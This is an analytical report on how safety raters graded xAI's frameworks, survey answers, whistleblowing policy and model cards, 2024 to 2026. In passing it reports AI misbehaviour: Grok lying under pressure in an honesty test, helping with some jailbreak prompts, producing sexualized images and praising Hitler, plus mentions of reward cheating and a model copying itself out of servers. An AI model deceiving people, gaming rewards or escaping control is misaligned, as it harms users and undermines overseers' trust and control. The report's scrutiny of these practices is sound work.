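The Future of Life Institute's panel reached much the same view of xAI's framework in December 2025, giving it a D+. The panel credited xAI with setting numerical thresholds but found that the framework covered too few risks and didn't tie crossing a threshold to any particular safeguard.

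In July 2026 the panel gave xAI a D for its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's table of grades. The reviewers found the threat modeling useful, but objected mainly that xAI had named neither a final decision-maker nor an oversight body. The Future of Life Institute considered the thresholds non-binding in practice as a result. A threshold can only constrain a company if someone is responsible for declaring that a model has crossed it, preferably someone other than the people who want to release the model.

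The panel had probably read the December 2025 version, but the June 2026 version doesn't resolve the objection. Its governance section has two sentences, in which xAI says it has governance structures designed to meet legal requirements and conducts legal and compliance reviews. It doesn't name a person or body that can stop a release. xAI has also removed the numbers the panel liked in December.

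The panel that gave xAI a D and SaferAI, which gave it 16 percent, assessed closely related documents and found the same problems. The D looks harsher partly because the panel was comparing xAI with eight other developers, including Anthropic, which got a B-, and OpenAI, which got a C+. SaferAI's group also included companies such as Cohere and Magic, whose frameworks are thinner than xAI's.

### AI Lab Watch

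AI Lab Watch was more demanding than SaferAI, because it did not give high scores for promises alone. xAI got 0 percent for planning. Its only respectable result in the July 2025 edition was 28 percent for sharing information about risks. Sharing information was also xAI's strongest domain in that month's AI Safety Index.

Low scores were common on this scorecard, so xAI's 0 percent is less unusual than it sounds. One category measured whether companies were preparing to protect their models from the most capable state hackers. Stein-Perlman recorded that five of the seven companies got 0 percent in it and the best got 5 percent. Google DeepMind, one of the better performers, scored only 20 percent overall.

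The companies' order also depended on what each scorecard counted. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, at 20 percent to 5 percent, while SaferAI put Meta ahead by a point. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower focus. They say Meta had made more explicit commitments in its framework, while other raters also gave credit for things like safety research and model cards.

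xAI published its August framework and its first model card soon after the July scores came out. Stein-Perlman reviewed both. He thought the framework would do very little to reduce risk and showed that xAI was not thinking seriously about catastrophes. In his opinion the measures against misuse were disappointing but mattered much less, because they addressed only a fraction of the possible misuse. This is where he and SaferAI differ most. SaferAI gave xAI some of its best marks for the plan to block biological and chemical weapons, while Stein-Perlman cared more about models that work against their developers, and on that subject xAI had offered little beyond the honesty test.

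The scorecard doesn't cover the December or June frameworks because his updates ended in September 2025. His written comments on xAI are more useful than his scores because they identify specific faults in a public document.

### Stanford's transparency index

xAI first appeared in Stanford's index in the December 2025 edition. Its score was 14 out of 100, which put it level with the image-generation company Midjourney at the bottom, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. IBM came out far ahead with 95. Transparency was falling across the industry that year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records a drop in the average score from 58 to 40, and companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. The four companies that Stanford was scoring for the first time all landed in the bottom half, as Stanford (2025)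 reported.

Stanford's team based xAI's score on Grok 3, even though Grok 4 had been out for months. Seven of the thirteen companies wrote their own reports for the index, and Stanford's team compiled the other six, including those for xAI and Anthropic, according to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) from CRFM, the Stanford center that runs the index. A company that writes its own report presumably has a better chance of getting credit for everything it has disclosed, but Meta submitted one and still scored only 31.

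Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* records that xAI had provided no information about how it gets the data to train its models, one of the questions on which it scored zero. Developers can answer this question by naming their methods, such as crawling the web, licensing data or hiring people to write examples.

xAI did give a partial answer later that month, when a California law required one. At the end of its December 30 framework, xAI wrote that it trains Grok on public internet data, data from its users and contractors, data that it buys or licenses, and synthetic data generated for the purpose. That might have been enough for the point on data methods. It wouldn't have made Grok any safer, though, and the same is true of many of the other 85 points that xAI missed.

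## How did xAI answer the index's survey?

xAI filled in the index survey for the first three editions of the AI Safety Index and sent nothing for the fourth. Other raters have worked mainly from what xAI published, so these answers are the fullest record of the company responding to a rater's questions. The 2024 answers were short, informal and often unflattering to xAI. In 2025 the company described a private whistleblowing policy, and its terms seemed to change a good deal between June and October.

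### Which companies have answered

For the first edition, the Future of Life Institute sent six companies 85 questions on subjects ranging from office security to human extinction. Only xAI and Zhipu AI filled in the questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta emailed links to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to share anything.

The institute cut the survey to 34 questions for July 2025 and focused it on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, including whistleblowing, outside testing and how their own staff use new models. More companies took part after that.

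| Edition | Questions | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 85 | xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| July 2025 | 34 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| December 2025 | 34 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
| July 2026 | 35 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

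xAI started as one of only two companies willing to answer, and it is now the only one that has stopped. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has answered every time. Meta answered for the first time in 2026, so the total stayed at five even without xAI.

In 2024 the institute told reviewers to ignore the survey when they graded Transparency and Communication. It then deducted a fixed amount from that grade for each company that hadn't engaged with the questions, apparently including those that had only sent links.

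The size of the deduction is unclear. It is one "grade step" in the main text of the 2024 edition, which would normally mean the difference between a C and a C-, or 0.3 on the grade-point scale. In the instructions to reviewers, it is one "grade point," which is a whole letter. The institute may have meant the same thing by both terms, since it described a small bonus it considered for less powerful companies as a third of a "grade step" in one place and a third of a "point" in another. If a step was a point, the penalty was a full letter grade.

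The size of the deduction matters for xAI, which scored 2.23 in Transparency and Communication and 0.75 overall. If xAI had refused to answer, a deduction of 0.3 from its domain score would have lowered its overall score to 0.70, still a D-. A deduction of 1.0 would have lowered it to 0.58, an F, and put xAI last, behind Meta. If the deduction was 1.0, Anthropic's 1.63 in the domain was 2.63 before the penalty, and xAI ranked first there because Anthropic sent links.

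The methodology of the later editions doesn't mention an automatic deduction. Survey engagement is now one of the indicators under information sharing, which had six in July 2025 and has had ten since December 2025. Reviewers decide how much it counts.

### What xAI said in 2024

The institute asked xAI whether an internal audit team checked its risk management. xAI replied, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings" to find out what was going on. In its grading sheet, the institute attributes this answer to xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks. He also directs the Center for AI Safety, whose benchmarks the institute later added to its current harms domain. As an adviser, Hendrycks may not have known everything about the company, and some of his answers read like informed guesses.

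When the institute asked whether any internal body, such as an ethics board, reviewed decisions to release powerful models, xAI wrote "Not E's style," presumably meaning Elon Musk's. The institute's grading sheet lists Musk as xAI's only director, so there was no separate board to overrule him. xAI apparently left blank a question about whether it had a chief risk officer, an independent executive responsible for risks to society.

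xAI's security answers were the most worrying. It said that in February 2024 it had no cybersecurity experts working on frontier AI, while Zhipu AI reported 50. It held none of the five security certifications on the institute's list. It didn't require staff to use multifactor authentication on all platforms or to take regular security training, and one person could change the systems that deployed its models without anyone else's approval. Guards, access logs, cameras and restricted key cards protected some of its workplaces but not all of them.

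xAI was less than a year old in February 2024, and a young company will often put off this kind of work. Still, the answers help with a question that SaferAI's 2025 scores left open, which was whether xAI had good security that it kept quiet about. By its own account, it had very little in 2024.

xAI had also done little to assess its models. It hadn't consulted leading experts about any of the six kinds of risk on the institute's list, which included biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves or deceive people. It didn't assess risks before training a model. The institute asked whether xAI tested models during training for early signs of catastrophic capabilities, and xAI replied, "Currently N/A since the models are not frontier."

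That answer was partly fair. Grok 2, the model the institute graded, scored 1248 on a public leaderboard of chatbots, behind OpenAI's leading model at 1300. But Meta's best model scored only 1252, and Meta had tested whether it could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, which apply to frontier AI.

xAI named Surge and Scale for outside testing and said it might also work with "Black Swan AI," probably a slip for Gray Swan, a company that tests models' resistance to attack. It didn't say what Surge and Scale had tested or how much access they had. Both companies sell training data to AI developers, so they had a commercial reason to please xAI. The institute still recorded them as outside testers, although its table of dangerous-capability evaluations has "No" in every row for xAI. In 2026, the institute began asking companies to disclose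 whether their outside evaluators depended on them financially.

xAI also told the institute that it:

- did not monitor users' conversations in order to ban people who used Grok for harmful or illegal purposes
- did not restrict Grok's answers to particular prompts to prevent serious misuse
- did not notify governments of large training runs, security breaches or incidents
- did not watermark Grok's output
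- used people's conversations with Grok for training by default
- trained on copyrighted work without the creators' consent or payment

Zhipu AI gave the opposite answer to almost all of these questions. Nobody checked the answers, and Chinese law requires some of the practices it reported, so this doesn't prove that Zhipu AI was safer. Zhipu AI also declined to answer several harder questions, writing "Not convenient to disclose." xAI gave reviewers more information on subjects such as internal oversight.

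### What xAI promised in 2024

Hendrycks presented several of the gaps as temporary. When asked about a safety team, he answered, "Not yet but interviews starting." He said xAI would write up its whistleblower protections "soon" and that an upcoming "RSP" (responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for its safety framework) would state how much risk the company was willing to accept. xAI didn't publish research, but Hendrycks thought it would publish its work on safety.

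xAI also described a threshold that it had not announced in public. It would stop giving away a model's weights once the model reached the level of an expert virologist or could attack critical infrastructure. At the same level, it would restrict fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further for their own purposes, and check the identity of people who wanted access. The idea resembles the tests of virology and hacking that xAI listed in its draft framework the following February. In 2024, though, xAI named no test or score that would show when a model had reached the threshold.

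The institute told companies that the panel would use their answers to one section of the survey to grade their plans for existential safety. xAI supplied a link to its blog post announcing Grok. The post lists research directions, including formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does what it should, and tools to help people supervise AI systems. It contains no plan for controlling a model more capable than people. The grading sheet also included a public remark by Musk that he thought a maximally curious AI would favor humanity because people are interesting. The panel gave xAI an F.

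The same section included questions about how concerned companies were about extreme risks. Only one company seems to have answered, and it was probably xAI, because Zhipu AI left the comment box at the end of that section empty after filling in every earlier one. The company was "very concerned" about human extinction, AI escaping human control, mass-casualty weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks and extreme concentrations of power, and "somewhat concerned" about mass unemployment. It said it could not currently safely handle AI as capable as people. Its plan for preventing people from gradually losing power to AI was "Exploring governance structures."

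These answers fit what Musk has said in public and the views of Hendrycks, whose center organized a well-known statement on the risk of extinction. xAI had told the institute that its technology might kill everyone and that it had nobody working full-time on preventing this. The institute also asked companies what probability of a global catastrophe they would accept without pausing development, and neither xAI nor Zhipu AI answered.

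### The whistleblowing policy

By the second survey, in May and June 2025, xAI had a whistleblowing policy. It didn't publish the policy, but it answered all 16 of the questions the Future of Life Institute counted as relevant, as did OpenAI. Zhipu AI, the only other company that took part, skipped the questions on whistleblowing. The institute published all three companies' full responses.

xAI answered the same questions again in October for the December edition, and many of the answers were different. The table compares them with OpenAI's October answers.

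| | xAI, June 2025 | xAI, October 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy published | No | No | Yes |
| Starting an investigation | Needs management's approval | Independent, and can bring in outside experts | Independent, and can bring in outside experts |
| Anonymous reports | Not allowed | Allowed, with no technical protection specified | Allowed, with technical protection |
| Concerns covered | Illegal acts, safety concerns, pressure to lower safety standards, misleading statements | Illegal acts | Illegal acts, breaches of the safety framework, safety concerns, pressure to lower safety standards |
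| Retaliation explicitly banned | Five of the seven listed forms | None of the listed forms | General ban, with harassment named |
| Deadlines for handling reports | None | None | None |

xAI's reason for keeping the policy private in June was that it "Only applies to xAI employees." The same is largely true of any company's whistleblowing policy, including OpenAI's. Publishing a policy lets outsiders check it and helps staff compare their protections with those at other companies. xAI was not alone in keeping quiet, though. Anthropic's policy was also private in October 2025, although Anthropic said it expected to publish more soon.

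The requirement for management's approval was the most serious weakness in the June version. According to the answers published by the Future of Life Institute, if an xAI engineer believed that managers had hidden the results of a dangerous-capability evaluation, the engineer could have reported this to human resources or a government authority, but not anonymously under the policy. Human resources would then have needed management's approval to investigate. The policy protected only current employees from retaliation, so it would not have covered a contractor who had seen the same results.

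The process looked much better in October. According to the answers published by the Future of Life Institute, the engineer could have reported anonymously to the legal department, human resources, a manager or a government authority. The people handling the report could have investigated senior managers without asking permission. But the policy now explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. Hiding a bad test result may be irresponsible without being illegal, and in that case the policy wouldn't have covered the engineer's complaint.

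xAI may have rewritten the policy over the summer, or different people may have read the same policy differently. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile without a rewrite, since a policy either allows anonymous reports or it doesn't. The October answer on anonymous reporting matched the framework xAI published in August, which also promised it. The framework promised protection from retaliation too, but xAI told the institute in October that its policy didn't explicitly ban dismissal, demotion, pay cuts or any other form of retaliation on the list. A general promise might still cover all of these, but nobody outside xAI can tell without seeing the policy.

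OpenAI's policy was clearly stronger overall, and in October OpenAI accepted reports through its board and an independent third party as well as its own staff. But the policy shared some of the gaps in xAI's, including the lack of deadlines for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation. OpenAI said it fully protected people who took concerns outside the company, including to journalists in some circumstances, but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies. In June xAI said none of its employment agreements contained clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns, whereas OpenAI said some of its confidentiality clauses could limit public disclosure. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published its policy only after the press exposed restrictive clauses in its agreements with departing staff.

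### Models used inside the company

AI companies often let staff use a new model before its public release, for example to write code or run experiments. This can be risky if the model is good at hacking or acts against its instructions, because it may have access to the company's systems. A framework that only restricts public release doesn't address this risk.

In the answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, xAI said it had no formal risk management requirements for using models internally. The only safeguard it selected from the institute's list was logging everything staff typed into a model and everything the model produced, and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. Logs are much more useful for working out what went wrong afterward than for stopping a problem. xAI did not select the options for checking the logs for abnormal activity or blocking suspicious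 output as it appeared. Zhipu AI selected both and said it had formal requirements, though less strict than those for public release.

xAI apparently gave the same answer about formal requirements in October, according to the responses that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published with the December edition. By then it had a finished safety framework, so the framework hadn't changed the answer.

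OpenAI's answer was longer than xAI's but less different than it looked. OpenAI said its framework required additional safeguards during development for any model at its "Critical" capability level, and that it had no such models. It did not say what it required for the models it did have. It also said that outside testers examined its models only after staff were already using them widely. In July 2026 the institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use beforehand.

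### How the answers have held up

xAI kept its promise to publish a framework, and also its promise on whistleblower protections, if a private policy counts. The 2024 answers on misuse became out of date as well, once xAI described its filters for biological and chemical weapons in the August 2025 framework.

The safety team is harder to assess. Two years after xAI said that interviews were starting, the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company. But xAI had just declined to answer the survey's nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams, so it may have had safety staff whom the institute didn't know about. Still, a substantial team would normally have produced visible work, such as published research, and in the same edition the institute also found no sign that xAI was working on existential safety.

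xAI's claim that its models were "not frontier" stopped being a reason to skip testing by July 2025 at the latest, when it released Grok 4. It published more about its testing after that. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute still asked xAI for more detail about its methods, and for more testing before release than Grok 4 had received.

xAI's 2024 answer about deepfakes now looks especially bad. The company said people could not use its systems to make deepfakes of a specific individual. By the summer of 2026, the panel was criticizing xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexualized images. xAI's image tools had changed since 2024, so the answer may have been accurate then, but neither xAI nor the institute offered any evidence for it at the time.

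### "It's a PBC"

In 2024, the institute also asked whether xAI had published an explanation of how it made important decisions about its models. xAI replied, "It's a PBC," meaning a public benefit corporation. Directors of most American companies are expected to put shareholders' financial interests first, but directors of a benefit corporation may also weigh society's interests, which could make it easier to delay a profitable but dangerous model. Musk had registered xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation whose stated purpose was to create a material positive impact on society and the environment.

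xAI's answer was probably already wrong when the company gave it. In August 2025 CNBC reported that, according to Nevada state records, xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status by May 9, 2024. The institute gathered evidence for the first edition between May 14 and November 27 of that year, so xAI would have answered at least five days after the change.

There is no sign that Hendrycks meant to mislead anyone. xAI had not announced the change, and an outside adviser could easily have missed a filing in Nevada. The institute missed it too. In its grading sheet, it cited press coverage of xAI's original registration and wrote that Musk had a mandate to prioritize safety because of the company's status. It also described xAI in the published results as formally registered as a public benefit corporation.

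Correcting the error would not have improved xAI's governance grade, an F with a score of 0.57. At worst, it would have lowered that score to 0 and the overall score by nearly 0.10. xAI's overall score was only 0.05 above the minimum for a D-, so the correction would have lowered the overall grade to an F if the company's legal status had accounted for more than about half of its governance score. Reviewers may well have given legal status less weight than that, since they criticized xAI for having no internal body to review releases.

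The mistake matters mainly because it raises doubts about the other answers. Anyone could have checked xAI's legal status in public records, yet the error was still published. Outsiders can't check most of the survey, including the answers on security practices, logging and the whistleblowing policy.

### Why xAI stopped answering

The institute emailed the 2026 survey to companies on April 20 and stopped collecting evidence on June 3, a little over six weeks later. In October 2025, it gave companies 18 days to respond, and xAI answered in time. The July 2026 edition records that xAI "failed to submit for the first time" but gives no reason, and xAI has not publicly given one.

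xAI's failure to answer may have been a side effect of its reorganization. SpaceX had bought xAI eleven weeks before the survey went out. If the person who usually answered had left or changed jobs, the email could have gone to someone who didn't know what it was or had no authority to reply. Hendrycks identified himself in 2024, but the published 2025 answers don't say who wrote them. This explanation doesn't require a change of policy at xAI, and it would become less likely if xAI also ignored the next survey.

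xAI may instead have decided that answering wasn't worth the trouble. It had cooperated three times and never got better than a D. Its frank answers had also given reviewers material for criticism, such as the absence of any formal rules for internal use. On the other hand, refusing to answer could only hurt its grade, so this explanation works best if xAI no longer cared much about the index.

Lawyers could also have advised against answering. By 2026 California had a frontier AI law in force, and other states were following. A company that describes its internal practices to a nonprofit creates a public record that a regulator or plaintiff could compare with its official documents. The two sets of whistleblowing answers from 2025 show how easily such a record can become inconsistent. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta face many of the same rules, and all four answered, Meta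 for the first time.

A less flattering possibility is that xAI had less to report than before and preferred not to say so. The institute found no safety team at xAI, and the framework xAI published on June 30, four weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence, dropped the company's promises on anonymous reporting and retaliation. Both facts are consistent with this explanation. But xAI had far less to report in 2024 and still answered, with remarks that few companies would have approved. It was a much smaller company then, and an adviser with strong views on AI risk was writing the replies.

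The available evidence fits all of these explanations, and more than one could be true. The latest public account of xAI's whistleblowing policy dates from October 2025, and xAI has never published the policy itself, so outsiders don't know whether its staff can still report a safety problem anonymously.

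## What did xAI say and change after the grades were published?

xAI has said almost nothing in public about its grades. Its only known reply to a rating from the Future of Life Institute or SaferAI is three words long: "Legacy media lies," which it sent to Reuters in December 2025. Its actions went further. In August 2025 it published a finished safety framework and its first test results, about a month after the institute had asked for both, and it has published more since. But xAI also faced an international pledge, a European code of practice and a California law, and these explain most of what it did better than the grades do.

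### "Legacy media lies"

Kachwala (2025) included xAI's reply in Reuters' story on the December 2025 index, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, and wrote that it "seemed to be an automated response." It very likely was. In an earlier version of the story, reposted by LexisNexis, xAI had already replied while the other seven companies had not. xAI also sent the same words to journalists who were asking about something else. Reuters got them after asking about sexualized images of children that Grok had produced (*Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*), and the news agency AFP had the same experience (IO+, *xAI's 'Legacy Media Lies' collides with the European rule of law*). So xAI probably wasn't commenting on the index itself, and perhaps nobody there read the question.

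Two other companies gave Reuters a statement. Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities." OpenAI said that it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research, spends heavily on safety research and tests its models "rigorously." Neither company addressed a specific criticism or said whether it thought its grade was fair. Readers can partly check OpenAI's claims against its published documents. The other five companies, including Anthropic, which had the best grade, did not respond to Reuters.

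xAI responded even less to the other ratings. Chow reported no comment from xAI on SaferAI's first scores in October 2024, and Axios reported none on the July 2026 index. There is no known statement from xAI or Musk about the index's first two editions or SaferAI's July 2025 score. Musk and his staff post constantly on X, so one of them may have mentioned a grade there without news outlets noticing. As far as the press coverage shows, nobody at xAI has disputed a grade on its merits.

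Mistral criticized the index in July 2026, after it finished last. It told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because their customers then decide which safety controls to add. Mistral also argued that outsiders can examine an open model, whereas a few companies decide privately how safe a closed one is. Critics could answer that customers can remove safeguards as easily as they add them, but Mistral at least made an argument about the method.

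xAI had arguments available too. It had missed a D- by only 0.05 points, and its new framework had taken effect a week before the institute published a grade for an older one. Musk was certainly talking to the public that week. One day after the index came out, xAI launched Grok 4.5, which Musk promoted on X as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

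Dan Hendrycks, the safety adviser who had answered the first survey, came closest to a rebuttal. In July 2025, some critics said xAI had done no safety testing on Grok 4. Hendrycks denied this on X and said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). He was answering critics of the launch rather than the institute, which had graded Grok 3. His answer wouldn't have helped xAI's grade much, since reviewers can't assess results they haven't seen.

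xAI does respond in detail to some kinds of criticism. In the same month, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, and xAI apologized for "the horrific behavior many experienced." When Grok 4 showed similar problems, the company explained two of the causes in a post. One was that the model had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and picked up a meme about its earlier behavior. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions and put the details on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It has never given that kind of explanation for a missing policy or a weak framework.

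The institute is hardly a stranger to Musk, who supported it in its early years, as Kachwala noted.

### Which recommendations did xAI follow?

The institute gives each company a short list of recommendations with its grades. The table tracks the recommendations to xAI from July 2025 to December 2026. It covers only what outsiders can see, and xAI may have done more in private.

| Edition | Recommendation | What xAI did next | Status |
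|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Publish the results of its safety tests | Published a model card for Grok 4 on August 20, 2025, and cards for later models | Done |
| July 2025 | Strengthen the draft framework | Finished it on August 20, 2025, and revised it on December 30, 2025 and June 30, 2026 | Partly done. It covers more risks but no longer has numerical thresholds |
| July 2025 | Publish the whistleblowing policy | Described the policy to the institute in October 2025 | Not done |
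| December 2025 | Explain test methods in more detail | Described each test briefly in the Grok 4.6 card of August 12, 2026 | Partly done |
| December 2025 | Test more before release than it had for Grok 4 | Made evaluations a condition of public release on June 30, 2026 | Unclear, since xAI hasn't said how much testing it does |
| July 2026 | Build a substantial safety team and engage with existential safety | No known announcement | No sign of it |
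| July 2026 | Widen dangerous-capability evaluations, including to AI research | Reported three tests of AI research and engineering in the Grok 4.6 card | Partly done |
| July 2026 | Tie thresholds to deployment decisions | No known change since the June 30 framework, which came out a week before the recommendation | Not done |

Publishing test results is xAI's clearest improvement. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out six weeks after the model and about five weeks after the July index. The card sorts the behaviors xAI tests into three groups: abuse potential (how easily someone can make the model help with something harmful), concerning propensities (tendencies such as deceiving the user), and dual-use capabilities (skills that can serve both good and bad ends, such as hacking). xAI tests separate behaviors because, it argues, different disasters depend on different ones. For instance,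 a terrorist group making a chemical weapon would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge, while a model trying to copy itself out of the company's servers would need to manipulate people and hack systems. xAI's 2026 framework uses the same three groups.

Model cards then became routine. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17, the company reused its refusal test from earlier cards, so readers could compare one model with the next. It did so again in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) in April. By August 2026 the delay had gone. The Grok 4.6 card is dated August 12, which is also the day the company put that model on the European market, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). (SpaceXAI is the name xAI now uses on its cards.)

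xAI's record on its framework is more mixed. It finished the document, as the institute had asked, and then seems to have broken it almost at once. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, soon after publishing the August framework and that the release violated the framework's terms, according to xAI's own documents.

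xAI has not published its whistleblowing policy. By July 2026 only two of the nine companies had done so, Anthropic and OpenAI, so this was the recommendation that xAI's competitors had also found easiest to ignore.

### The July 2026 recommendations

The institute made its latest recommendations only five months ago, which is a short time to hire a safety team, but xAI has said nothing to suggest that it is hiring one. In its June framework, xAI described "risk owners" who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for serious incidents, but it didn't say who or how many they are. Neither the framework nor the Grok 4.6 card describes a safety team.

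xAI has reported more on AI research, though with a different purpose from the panel's. The panel wants companies to test whether a model can do the work of AI researchers, because such a model could speed up the development of even stronger models until people can no longer check them properly. In July a reviewer listed the lack of this data among the "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a section on exactly this ability.

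The main test uses tasks from the daily work of xAI's engineers, such as debugging the systems that train models and finding cases where a model has cheated to earn a reward in training. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1 percent, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 55.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 52.1 percent. Separately, xAI asked an earlier version of Grok 4.6 to make itself run faster. In five hours it worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes to the code. Three now run in the live service, where they have sped up one stage of processing by 1.5 percent and another by 3.1 percent.

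These gains are small, but the trial is a working example of a model improving the system that runs it. xAI reported it as an achievement and expects progress in this area to make its models better at other kinds of work. The panel now has some of the data it wanted, but xAI has not treated automated AI research as a risk. The subject isn't among the four risk areas in its framework, and xAI set no level of ability at which it would slow down or add safeguards.

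The recommendation also probably came too late to have inspired these tests. SpaceXAI's earlier *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, online by July 17, already had a section on research and development. xAI launched that model the day after the institute published its recommendations, so it had almost certainly chosen the tests before they came out.

xAI's treatment of thresholds is the weakest part of its response. In the June framework it made evaluations "a precondition for release" and promised to go ahead only when it finds a model's risks acceptable. This sounds binding, but the Grok 4.6 card shows how little it tells outsiders. SpaceXAI wrote that the model scores "below the FAIF safety thresholds" on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, FAIF being its abbreviation for the framework. It also wrote that the framework defines those thresholds. The published framework contains no such figures.

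Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test with its safeguards switched off, which makes the claim hard to interpret. In its February 2025 draft, xAI suggested a threshold of 15 percent on this test, with safeguards in place, and noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, but if they are comparable, Grok 4.6 scored about three times the experts' average and is still below the threshold. The current threshold would then be above 67 percent, unless xAI now measures the danger in some other way. xAI may have good reasons for a much higher limit, such as confidence in its filters, but it hasn't published them.

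Its results for the safeguards themselves have the same problem. Compared with Grok 4.5, the new model:

- helped with 0.04 percent of a standard set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), down from 0.73 percent
- helped with 3.9 percent of the requests in StrongREJECT, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks, up from 1.5 percent
- recognized and refused every dangerous request in xAI's own biology and chemistry sets, up from about 97 percent
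- gave an unsafe response to 0.84 percent of prompts about self-harm, up from 0.50 percent
- lied under pressure 1.9 percent of the time in a modified version of the MASK honesty test, up from 0.67 percent

All of these rates are low, but three got worse. In the card, xAI doesn't say whether 3.9 percent is acceptable or what rate would have delayed the launch. xAI also corrected its results for hacking safeguards, self-harm and honesty five days after publishing them. To its credit, it listed the corrections, but it had already released the model.

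The Grok 4.6 card has twenty-one pages on how well the model does useful work and eleven on its dangerous abilities and safeguards. xAI says the card's main purpose is to show where the model is most useful. In a version of the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI promised not to restrict any legitimate use of the model.

xAI has begun to use outside testers for at least one severe risk. It gave evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and says they confirmed its own findings on the model's hacking ability. Because xAI hasn't named the evaluators, outsiders can't judge how independent they are. Still, this goes further than the outside testing xAI described in its 2024 survey answers.

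Grok 4.7 followed on September 21, and Deutscher (2026) mentioned its safety improvements in the headline, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. The model has an official card covering its abilities and safeguards, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. In November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered a late stage of training before a planned limited rollout (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). Companies limit rollouts for many reasons, so this doesn't mean that a test result prompted the plan.

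### Did the grades cause the changes?

A deadline xAI had already accepted explains its first framework more simply than SaferAI's grade does. xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the signatories promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. xAI's draft is dated nine days after that summit ended. The timing also fits a response to SaferAI. After giving xAI a zero in October 2024, Siméon Campos told Chow that he hoped the company would publish something within six months, and xAI published its draft in less than five.

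The pledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because Z.ai and Mistral signed it too, and neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai had also received poor grades for frameworks in every edition of the index, so even a broken pledge and repeated poor grades don't always lead a company to publish one.

The index's first edition had no visible effect on xAI's testing. The panel gave the company 0 for risk assessment in December 2024, and xAI then released Grok 3 and Grok 4 without publishing any test results. It published its first results eight months after the grade.

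The strongest evidence that the index influenced xAI comes from August 2025. In July the institute had asked xAI to publish its evaluations and strengthen its framework, and five weeks later xAI did both on the same day. However, xAI was already three months late with a framework update it had promised in February, and European rules for developers of general-purpose AI had started to apply on August 2. Outside researchers were also criticizing the lack of a Grok 4 report, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic called "reckless," according to Nolan. Because these pressures overlapped, nobody outside xAI can tell how much the index contributed.

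The later revisions are easier to explain, because xAI cited the laws and codes it was following. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, in September 2025. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists four duties that it places on certain developers:

- publish a safety framework
- post a report before making a new frontier model available
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office
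- report critical safety incidents to the same office

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. xAI dated its revised framework December 30, 2025, and declared near the top that it complied. The second duty also makes model cards, or something very like them, a legal requirement for new frontier models. xAI was already publishing cards by then, but the law gives it a strong reason not to go back to launching models without them. A separate part of the law protects certain employees who report dangers, so some xAI staff have legal protection whatever the company's unpublished policy says.

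The European code had an even clearer effect on the June 2026 framework. In the summer of 2025, xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security, but not those on transparency and copyright. In the framework's footnotes, xAI credited the safety chapter for the document's terminology and choice of risk areas.

SaferAI had marked down the August 2025 framework for omitting manipulation and automated AI research without justification. Manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories to the European code must always consider, but automated AI research isn't. xAI added manipulation but not automated AI research. If it had been responding to SaferAI's criticisms, it would have had the same reason to add both.

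In December 2025, Stanford's index gave xAI no credit for explaining how it gets its training data. xAI has since published more on the subject, first to satisfy a California law and then in SpaceXAI's summary for the European market. The summary follows a standard European form. It has checkboxes for the amount of data and names a representative in Estonia.

In July 2026, the institute linked the new documents to the law, writing that xAI and four other companies had published and updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. New laws may soon lead xAI to make changes that the raters have failed to bring about. Illinois, for example, will require independent audits, and xAI has no known independent auditor for its framework.

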